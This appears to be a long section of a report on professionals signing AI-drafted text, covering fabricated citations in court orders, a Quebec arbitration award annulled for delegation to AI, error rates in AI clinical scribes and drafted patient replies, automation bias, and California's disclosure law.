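The trial judge's position resembles that of Peter LoDuca, whom Castel found to have acted in bad faith by signing the *Mata* brief unchecked, though judges have heavy caseloads and must rely on lawyers' candour to some extent. One respondent to the federal survey, with 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, reported being unlikely to catch invented citations in a brief unless the other side pointed them out. That is a fair excuse for missing a fake case in a brief, but a weaker one for an order, which is the court's own statement of the law and keeps a person in prison.

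### The Quebec arbitration

Two weeks before *Payne*, a Quebec judge annulled a decision by Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator (a private decision-maker whom the two sides choose). A care home operator had sought an estimated $1,225,000 for empty beds, and Jeanniot rejected the claim in August 2025 because the operator had given notice too late.

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had picked Jeanniot from a list of ten and were entitled to his own decision and reasons. Every article and case he relied on as legal support was fictitious. Sheehan concluded, on the balance of probabilities and without expert evidence, that Jeanniot had delegated his authority to AI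 and failed to review the result. A Quebec court cannot annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and the result here was defensible, since Sheehan noted that higher courts had upheld similar notice requirements. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

Fake citations are good evidence that a model wrote the passage and that nobody checked it, but they don't show that the model made the decision. Jeanniot might have made up his mind first and then asked a model for supporting cases. Sheehan answered that writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. If Jeanniot had looked up the cases, he might have changed his mind.

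*Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), by the international law firm Mayer Brown, called this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. Sheehan limited annulment to serious cases. He said that an award might survive if the arbitrator's use of AI was minor or concerned a side issue, and that in an ordinary appeal a correct ruling might stand despite the fake citations.

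### Policies for courts

California's courts began to regulate their own use of AI before the Neals and Wingate orders became news. On 18 July 2025, the state's Judicial Council approved a rule that requires each court to either ban generative AI or adopt a policy on its use (Clough, 2025, *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*). The council had already published a model policy, which courts may adapt or ignore (Judicial Council of California, 2025). It addressed judges' use of AI in deciding cases, where mistakes do the most harm, through a separate "standard of judicial administration", which in California is a recommendation and not a binding rule.

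New York's court system started work on an AI policy in April 2024 and issued it in October 2025, according to *A Code of Artificial Conduct*. People who work for the courts may use only approved AI tools, and only after a training course.

American courts were slower than bar associations to issue guidance on AI. California's State Bar published its advice to lawyers 20 months before the Judicial Council approved its rule, and the ABA's opinion came a year before the federal judiciary's interim guidance. Judges also seem to have taken up AI later than lawyers, so the gap would be smaller if measured from when each group began using it. English judges, by contrast, received their first guidance in December 2023, a month before the Bar Council advised barristers. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has since updated that guidance several times, most recently in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*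 (2025).

### Who can discipline a judge

An appeals court can reverse a judge's ruling or, in rare cases, reassign the case, but it does not fine or suspend the judge. Federal judges like Neals and Wingate hold office for life, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment. Under a 1980 statute, anyone can complain about a federal judge's conduct to the chief judge of the circuit. A council of judges can then reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. But the statute excludes complaints about whether a ruling was right, so a complainant would have to argue that failing to check the draft, or being evasive about it afterwards, was misconduct in itself. Neither Neals nor Wingate appears to have been publicly disciplined.

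Judges are hard to punish for good reason, since losing parties and politicians would otherwise use complaints to retaliate against judges whose rulings they dislike. The drawback is that the known penalties have fallen on other people. Neals and Wingate told the Senate that they had taken "appropriate action" over the intern's and the clerk's conduct, and in Georgia the prosecutor was suspended. Lawyers cannot shift the blame to their staff in this way. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit penalised Steven Howe himself for a draft that his staff had produced with CoCounsel.

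State judges are easier to discipline. New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct can admonish judges publicly or remove them. In November 2026, State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing "fabricated legal authority" (Queens Daily Eagle, *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors*, 2026). The commission would decide how culpable the judge was, whether the fabrication affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction. Hinchey hopes the bill will pass in 2027 and says it would be the first such law in the country.

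The commission can probably punish gross carelessness already, so lawyers could object to the bill as they did to certification rules, on the grounds that it restates an old duty. The bill is also narrow. The newspaper describes fabricated authority as nonexistent statutes and case law. Under that definition, the bill would cover the fake Fourth Circuit case in Wingate's corrected order, but not the invented parties and witnesses in his first order, or a real case cited for a point it does not support.

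## AI scribes and the clinical note

Doctors, like judges, sign text they did not draft. An AI scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, the entry in the patient's record of what the patient said, what the doctor found and what should happen next. Often only the doctor and the patient can tell whether a note is right, whereas anyone with a legal database can look up the cases cited in a judge's ruling.

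### How a scribe drafts a note

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes the main steps in producing a note with an AI scribe. A microphone, often in a phone, records the conversation. Speech recognition software transcribes it, and a language model summarises the transcript, usually following a template. Some products also draw on the patient's existing record, draft referral letters, assign clinical codes or suggest follow-up tasks. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that at Stanford Health Care's emergency department, the draft appeared within minutes, divided into history, examination, results, and assessment and plan. The doctor then edits the draft and signs it.

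Errors can enter at every step. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations, none involving real patients, through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 notes they produced. In one note, Cetraben, a cream for dry skin, became cetirizine, an antihistamine, probably through a mishearing. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

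The summary can also leave things out. One of the three products repeatedly omitted the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient, such as gastroenteritis, but kept the advice based on it. Two products invented physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the doctor said an examination was impossible, yet the note described the patient's rash under "physical examination".

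Wrong attribution is subtler, because every fact in the sentence may be real. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scribe that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Scribes also record possible events as actual ones. Fox and colleagues found notes that listed a heart tracing as done when the doctor had yet to arrange it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

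Some errors in an AI scribe's note begin in the conversation it records. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note, and another carried 12. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has little chance of noticing such mistakes.

### What the signature attests

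A clinician who signs a note adopts it as their own account of the consultation. Other clinicians rely on it when they treat the patient, American insurers use it to decide what to pay for, and it may serve as evidence in a negligence claim. But an ordinary signature does not record whether or how the clinician checked the draft.

Stanford's notes included a section documenting that the doctor had told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the text. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that doctors had guidelines on reviewing notes from the province's approved scribes but did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so.

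### Time saved and burnout

Health systems took up scribes early. In mid-2023, 112 primary care clinicians at Atrium Health in North Carolina were using Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Does AI make clinicians more efficient?*. Their use of electronic records and their financial results did not differ significantly from those of 103 colleagues without it. By August 2026, more than 40% of Australian doctors used scribes, according to a Digital Rights Watch report cited in Cullen's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (2026).

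The best evidence on what scribes do for doctors comes from randomised trials. Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran the largest, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). From November 2024 to January 2025, they assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to no scribe. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% fall with DAX could easily be due to chance. Nabla users saved about 41 seconds and the control group 18, according to HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits*.

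Physicians in the trial used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the averages probably understate what a regular user gains. Burnout and workload scores improved with both products. For example, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a four-point scale with DAX and by 0.23 with Nabla, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers said these secondary findings needed confirmation in larger trials.

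A trial at UW Health in Wisconsin found larger savings. It gave 66 clinicians access to a scribe at randomly assigned times, in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week period, and used those still waiting as the comparison. Burnout fell by 20% and time in notes by 21 minutes, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* gives the time saving as 0.36 hours a day and reports that professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. A third randomised trial, in which clinicians switched between two scribes, also found less burnout and less time spent on notes, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*.

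Larger non-randomised studies mostly found modest time savings. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, users spent 1.8 minutes less on notes per appointment than a control group, but no less time documenting after hours. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* compared more than 1,800 users with 6,770 other clinicians. One of its researchers thought the time saved probably didn't fully explain the changes in burnout. The most striking drop in burnout, from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which had no control group.

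Doctors know whether they have a scribe, so some of the improvement in how they feel may come from expecting to feel better. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis that covered 13 scribe studies, rated the evidence on burnout as limited and the evidence on time as low in certainty. Scribes probably still make the work feel lighter, since all three trials point in that direction. The time saved is less certain, and it is small per note.

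### How often the drafts are wrong

This matters for patients mainly because the drafts are not always reliable. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event.

Taylor and colleagues measured errors more closely in a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians rated 356 drafts that the scribe had written for them. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that was wrongly included or misattributed in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the other drafts were similar, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have had an error that serious in the draft.

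Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3% of the AI scribes' notes they examined. The scribes made up some names and dates that patient records might have supplied in a hospital, but they had no records to consult. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes had an error. Two AI models reviewed each suspected error and were told to reject it if they could reasonably defend what the note said. A third model settled disagreements. Clinicians then checked a sample of 33 errors and upheld 32.

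The results depended heavily on how strict those instructions were. When the researchers gave one model a lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error, depending on the standard. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the vendor also explains how it counted errors.

Error rates also depend on whether a study counts sentences or notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences written by language models. If errors fell independently, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one, which is close to the figure of one note in three. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the hallucinations the doctors found could have affected the patient's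 diagnosis or management.

Doctors also make mistakes in their own notes. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Fox and colleagues also cite an independent comparison of 11 scribes with 18 human note-takers. The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality, though the comparison covered only five standardised cases.

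Ontario's process for buying AI scribes shows how little weight a buyer may give accuracy. The province's procurement agency gave vendors two simulated consultations to turn into notes. Of the 20 scribes it approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information, such as "no masses found". Accuracy counted for 4% of the score and a presence in Ontario for 30%, and a vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still won approval.

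### What clinicians change before signing

These error rates are for drafts, which a clinician can correct before they enter the record. At UC Davis, the vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. The median physician edit changed 9% of the words, and 14.9% of the notes had no changes. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words.

A doctor may read a note and approve it without editing it. The physicians had no complaint about 68% of the drafts they rated, so this could have happened with many of them. A doctor may also edit a note without checking the facts, since many edits concern style or billing. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites an earlier analysis in which clinicians edited most notes and worked hardest on the assessment and plan. That focus is sensible because this section contains their reasoning, but the medication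 list may get less attention as a result.

The most important question for a norm of review is whether doctors edit less as they come to trust a scribe, and there is very little evidence on it. UC Davis's pilot lasted only two months and did not report a trend. Taylor and colleagues recommended tracking the share of unedited notes over time as a warning that doctors were becoming less vigilant. But doctors might also edit a smaller share of the words because the software had improved, so a hospital would have to check signed notes against recordings to tell which had happened.

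### Consent to recording

Laws on recording conversations are much older than AI scribes. Most American states require only one participant's consent, which the doctor can give, but California has required the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation since 1967. A California clinic therefore had a binding rule before it bought its first scribe, but it had no routine for asking patients.

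The lawsuits came after the tools were in daily use. Sharp HealthCare in San Diego began using a scribe called Abridge in April 2025, according to the complaint described in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). A patient sued in late November. He said he learned from reading his notes that his July appointment had been recorded, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. Patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare filed a similar proposed class action over Abridge in federal court on 8 April 2026, TechTarget reported.

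The most serious allegation is that the notes falsely stated that patients had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. The plaintiffs in the Sharp case and in another Californian suit, *Stewart v. Kurien*, both make this claim, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If this is true, doctors signed false statements about their own conduct, which they would have recognized as false if they had read them, without needing any medical judgment.

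England's health service, by contrast, does not require explicit consent for a scribe that supports a patient's own care, but it does require clinicians to be open about using one. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported this position on 2 April 2026, well after English clinics had started using the tools. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) found that 81% of people who took its survey wanted staff to tell them about a scribe and ask for consent. Of the 2,795 respondents who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though most of them may have seen clinicians who had no scribe.

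Asking patients about a scribe will make some of them hold back, because they will know that software is listening. In one survey, 23% of respondents said they would be comfortable with a scribe while discussing domestic abuse, compared with 48% for a routine check. Healthwatch England recommends telling patients about the scribe when they book and switching it off for sensitive subjects if they ask.

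### NHS England's guidance and its warning

NHS England published the first version of its scribe guidance on 27 April 2025, almost two years after Atrium's clinicians began using DAX Copilot but before most English patients had knowingly encountered an AI scribe. Under the current version, organisations should appoint a clinical safety officer, assess the risks, train staff, and make sure users review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. The risks it lists include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

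Within about two months, in June 2025, NHS England warned organisations not to use products that fell short of NHS standards, according to a summary by Surrey and Sussex LMCs, committees that represent local GPs. Any scribe that summarises consultations needs at least Class 1 registration as a medical device, and organisations or clinicians that use a non-compliant product are liable for it. NHS England would probably not have sent the warning unless people were already using such products, so in this respect the rule followed practice.

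NHS England has since set up a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their paperwork is complete. According to Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026), 27 scribes were in use by August 2026, and none was regulated as a medical device. This seems to conflict with the registration requirement. One possible explanation is that Class 1 is the lowest-risk category, in which manufacturers generally declare their own compliance, so a registered scribe need not have passed any independent test of accuracy.

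American hospitals wrote their own rules, some before using scribes widely. UC Davis ran its pilot to find errors before rollout. UW Health expanded from 66 licences to more than 600 only after its trial, and built a dashboard to monitor use. Both are careful institutions that publish research, whereas a small practice that buys a scribe by subscription may have no policy.

### Whether clinicians really review every note

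Vendors, hospitals and regulators all respond to concerns about errors by saying that a clinician reviews every note. This is partly true in practice. Doctors at UC Davis changed something in 85% of the notes for which editing data was available, so they must have opened those notes. But patients have told Healthwatch England about errors that their clinicians missed, including a misdiagnosis that staff described as a typo.

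Careful review can also use up most of the time a scribe saves. Suppose a note runs to 400 words and a doctor reads 240 words a minute. One extra reading takes 100 seconds, nearly all of the 1.8 minutes per appointment that scribe users saved in the controlled study. A doctor under pressure to see more patients could easily save that time by skimming the note or not reviewing it at all.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch by reading, because nothing on the page is wrong. The doctor has to remember what is missing, perhaps hours later and after a dozen other patients. A lawyer can always check a citation by opening the case, but a doctor can check a note against the conversation only if the product keeps the recording or transcript. Even then, listening to the whole consultation again would take longer than writing the note.

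The duty to review therefore places blame for errors on the clinician, whether or not it makes notes more accurate. This may be fair, since the clinician was in the room and is usually the only professional who can say what happened there. NHS England's guidance also warns that NHS organisations may be liable for claims involving AI, so the clinician need not bear the burden alone. But if a hospital relies on review without allowing time for it, the duty serves mainly to determine who is held responsible when something goes wrong.

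The opposing view is that ordinary review by trained people is good enough for most of this text. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies in Ontario's scribes a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and humans review the notes. A clinician's involvement does seem to help. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, found that approval rates were highest for notes clinicians had drafted with AI, though approved notes can still be inaccurate. Most of the errors at UC Davis were mild or moderate, and leaving out a remark about a patient's hobbies is harmless.

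That argument is persuasive for the narrative parts of a routine note but weaker for the whole note, because even a low-risk visit can produce a line in which an error could cause serious harm. In the study by Fox and colleagues, a scribe halved a dose of paracetamol, a routine prescription. Language models also write false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so errors may not stand out. Under a sensible standard, clinicians would read the history quickly and check the allergies, drugs, doses and examination findings carefully. Those parts are short, and mistakes in them are the most likely to hurt someone.

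Ontario's auditor recommended a stricter formal requirement that the software make users confirm they have reviewed each note. The procurement agency agreed to work with vendors to find out whether this was feasible. A confirmation button is easy to add, but doctors will soon learn to click it without reading the note, much as Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief. Hospitals would learn more by checking a random sample of signed notes against the recordings, with the patients' permission. They could then tell each doctor which errors he or she had missed.

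## AI-drafted replies to patients and whether doctors catch the errors

Patients of many American hospitals send questions through a portal, a website or app linked to their medical record. Since 2023, language models have drafted replies for some clinicians before they open the questions. The clinicians can edit, send or ignore the drafts. A patient may act on a reply within minutes, so a mistake in one can have consequences sooner than a mistake in a clinical note, which may sit in the record for months before anyone acts on it.

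### How the drafts reached doctors' inboxes

Portal messages increased by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and became a leading factor in clinician burnout, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024). In spring 2023, Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, announced with Microsoft that it was adding OpenAI's GPT-4 to its software. By that summer, clinicians at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego were using it to answer patients.

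At Stanford, a cheaper model first sorted each message into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. The software then gave GPT-4 a prompt for that category, along with the message, the last clinic note and details such as the patient's age and allergies. The clinician saw the draft with the patient's message and could click "start with draft" or "start blank reply". The system skipped messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. Doctors, nurses and clinical pharmacists all received drafts.

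In San Diego, AI-drafted replies to patients usually appeared within a minute. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a line, included in the drafts by default, telling the patient that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named doctor. A doctor who sent a draft unchanged would therefore have falsely told the patient that it had been edited.

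### Low use and little time saved

In Stanford's five-week pilot, 162 clinicians used AI drafts for an average of 20% of the replies that had one. In primary care, the average was 44% for pharmacists and 15% for physicians and advanced practitioners. Across all replies combined, clinicians used about one draft in seven. The time they spent on each reply did not change significantly. Their mental workload scores fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, but fewer than half of them completed both surveys and there was no control group. It is also hard to see how drafts that clinicians rarely used could have reduced their workload so much.

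The San Diego pilot had better controls. Fifty-two physicians volunteered and were randomly assigned to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, while 70 colleagues went without. Access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and the length of replies by 17.9%, but did not significantly change the time spent writing. In the group that started immediately, median reading time rose only from 26 to 31 seconds. A person can read about 20 words in five seconds, and two of the drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues published were 103 and 160 words long. Doctors probably skimmed or skipped many drafts, or read them properly only after deciding to use them.

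Later studies found much the same. At a New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The AI also drafted replies to the many messages that nobody answered. Clinicians at a Dutch hospital started from the draft in 58% of cases, but *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that extra reading cancelled out the time they saved in writing. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), researchers who analyzed 146,000 portal conversations concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. They seem to have estimated this from how AI replies differed from good human ones, and do not appear to have timed doctors at work.

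Low use limited the risk to patients, since a draft can't hurt anyone if it isn't sent. Some doctors also heavily edited the drafts they used. In one San Diego example, a patient was losing weight on a prescription drug, and the draft said the doctor could prescribe the dose the pharmacy had in stock. The doctor kept the pleasantries, removed the offer and asked what the patient thought about the high dose and its side effects.

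Clinicians will probably start from drafts more often as the drafts improve. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts from two newer, hospital-managed systems above Epic's on 51 messages. The gains were largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness. A warm, thorough draft is more tempting to send, so clinicians' use of drafts could grow faster than the drafts' accuracy.

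### What doctors leave in

In a 2023 experiment at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, six radiation oncologists each answered 26 invented questions from cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of using a large language model*). The oncologists judged that an unedited draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or did not make the urgency clear. These figures include only the dangers that the oncologists noticed, so the true rate may have been higher.

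The oncologists' own answers averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The drafts explained the condition and suggested self-care more often than the doctors' own answers did, but were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. In content, the edited replies were much closer to the drafts than to the doctors' own answers. Agreement between doctors also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

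The drafts may simply have reminded busy doctors of things worth saying. But Chen and colleagues suspected that the doctors had also adopted the model's assessment of the patient, even though they were supposed to use the model to communicate their own.

In a 2025 experiment at an Indian eye hospital, reported in *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues gave nine eye surgeons 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model what to change. The surgeons who edited directly made any changes to only 34 of the 144 drafts.

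Doctors corrected some plain errors in the AI drafts. One draft wrongly told patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, and another told them to fast for six hours when two would be enough. But one surgeon, who would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their head, left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

Surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write an answer themselves and 28 seconds to deal with a draft. Editing a draft took them 50 seconds, so nearly all the time saved came from drafts they approved unchanged. A hospital that buys the tool to save time therefore benefits when its doctors find little to correct.

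The patients might still have been better off with the edited drafts. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the directly edited answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. They rated seven of the 144 edited answers as harmful, compared with 14 of those written from scratch. Some of this advantage may come from length, since the edited answers averaged 335 characters and those written from scratch averaged 90.

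### Automation bias

Researchers in aviation first described automation bias. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it leads people to follow bad advice despite evidence against it, or to fail to do something because the machine did not prompt them. A doctor who sends a draft containing the wrong dose makes the first kind of error, called an error of commission, while one who forgets to send a patient to hospital because the draft did not mention it makes an error of omission. The Boston results suggest a risk of omission in particular, since the drafts so often failed to tell patients to come in.

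Neither the Boston nor the Indian team knew in advance which drafts were wrong, so they could not count the errors that doctors missed. Dratsch and colleagues could count missed errors in a mammogram experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, because they planted the errors themselves. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

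The same thing could plausibly happen with drafted replies, although answering a message is a different task from reading an X-ray. A doctor writing from scratch has to ask what the patient needs to know, but with a draft the doctor can ask only whether anything in it is bad enough to change, which is easier and sets a lower standard. Each good draft also gives the doctor a reason to read the next one less carefully. Fluent, confident prose may make this worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?* describes that as a concern that the studies it reviewed had not tested directly.

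In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals who used generative AI for clinical documentation, respondents said they verified 70% of its output on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had already seen errors checked more. Some of the unchecked text may have been safe to skim, and the survey could not show whether respondents were choosing sensibly what to check or being complacent.

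The Boston oncologists did not know the source of the messages they worked on. If those messages included the drafts, the oncologists cannot have been deferring to a machine, and the better explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer already on the page. A trainee's draft might then have had a similar effect. Asking doctors to decide on their main advice before they see the draft might reduce anchoring, but warning them about AI would do little.

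Doctors find many errors when that is their only task. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), doctors who examined 100 AI-drafted messages flagged at least one error in 57. Two versions of an automated checker flagged errors in 43 and 36. Many of these errors concerned the clinic's workflow, so not all of them endangered patients.

### How far small simulations can be trusted

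Six oncologists and nine eye surgeons are too few to represent a profession. The 156 assessments in Boston were not independent of one another, and even if they had been, the 7.1% figure would be compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 12%. GPT-4 also wrote the first drafts of the patients' questions. All the patients had cancer, which makes their symptoms more likely than most patients' to be urgent.

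The doctors in these experiments may have taken less care than usual because a bad answer would not harm anyone. They may also have taken more care, because they knew researchers were watching and had no patients waiting. Doctors in a real clinic often know the patient and can open the record, which should help them notice a wrong drug or a missed warning. The mammogram experiment had an unrealistically high error rate, 12 in 40, and it is unclear which way that biases the result. Frequent errors could keep people alert or show them that the product is bad.

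The models are also old, and better ones would change the reviewer's job. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 drafts a week. If 7% contain a serious error, the doctor sees seven such drafts a week and stays suspicious. If 0.5% do, the doctor sees one every two weeks and may well miss it. Patients are still safer at the lower error rate, because a doctor who misses every error lets through one every two weeks, while a doctor who catches half of the seven lets through three or four a week. Improving the drafts may therefore protect patients more than urging doctors to read them carefully.

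A hospital could measure how often clinicians catch errors in their daily work by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to their inboxes and blocking any they tried to send. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

### California's disclosure law

California has required some disclosure of AI use to patients since 1 January 2025, 25 months after ChatGPT's release. Assembly Bill 3030, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. Each message must include instructions for contacting a human and a notice that AI generated the message. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, and at both the start and end of a phone call. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills. Licensing boards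 handle violations by doctors.

None of this applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. In April 2024 the bill still required reviewed messages to carry a notice that AI had generated the text and a human had reviewed it. The notice was meant to let patients apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) shows that the exemption replaced this requirement on 27 June. In a letter by Farouk and Soares (2024), *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, the state's hospital and medical associations welcomed the latest amendment and took a neutral position. They wrote that patients want to know whether a message really came from their doctor or from AI, but when a doctor approves an AI draft unchanged, the message comes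 from both.

A good argument for the exemption is that patients would soon stop reading the notice if it appeared on every message with some AI text, just as judges learn less from disclosure as more lawyers use AI. Under the exemption, a notice means that no clinician has checked the message, which patients can act on. The exemption also gives clinics that want to avoid the notice a reason to arrange a review.

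But the exemption is based on the assumption that patients no longer need to be sceptical of a message once it has been reviewed. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters, makes the same criticism of supervised drafting in general, which relies on reviewers to detect every critical error even though automation bias may prevent that. The law does not define a review or require any record of one. The Indian surgeons would presumably have qualified for the exemption on all 144 drafts, including the 110 they left unchanged. A commentary on LexBlog warned health organisations not to let review become a rubber stamp, and said the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

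The exemption also covers most of what prompted the bill. Lisa Calderon, the bill's author, had cited pilots in which AI helped clinicians write to patients, and clinicians in those pilots chose whether to send each draft. San Diego's default line therefore went further than the law now requires. A California doctor who relies on the exemption doesn't sign a statement that the draft was checked, as a lawyer must under a court's certification rule.

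Some California lawmakers have since become more doubtful about human review. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes a later bill, AB 1979. Its author, Assembly member Bonta, argued that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", citing a 2023 study in which a biased AI model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. The July 2026 version would require clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can still exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. Epic opposed the bill, and the hospital association opposed it unless amended.

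### How patients react to disclosure

Patients mind being told that AI wrote a reply, but only slightly. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system read replies, written by either a doctor or ChatGPT, to invented messages about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Regardless of who had written the reply, the researchers randomly told readers that a human had written it, that AI had, or nothing about its author.

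Readers preferred ChatGPT's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, but they were 0.13 points less satisfied when told that AI was the author than when told that a human was. Of those told that AI had written the reply, 78% were still satisfied, compared with 82% of those told that a human had. The effect of disclosure did not vary significantly with the seriousness of the topic. Respondents were older and better educated than those who did not respond, and none of them was waiting for a real result.

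Hospitals would therefore lose little patient satisfaction by disclosing that AI drafted a reply. Readers who were told nothing responded much like those told that a human wrote the message, which suggests that people assume a doctor wrote it unless someone says otherwise. They would have trouble telling on their own. In an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, even health professionals recognised only half of the messages that doctors had written.

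When Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five ways of disclosing AI, the most popular was a statement that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That wording is fair if the doctor rewrote the draft but misleading if the doctor only approved it.

California's legislators had wanted patients to question bad advice, but the Duke experiment measured satisfaction. Doctors had checked ChatGPT's replies for accuracy before the panel read them, so the panel had no planted errors to find. A better test of the law's original purpose would give patients a reply containing a mistake, with or without a notice, and count how many call the clinic before following the advice.

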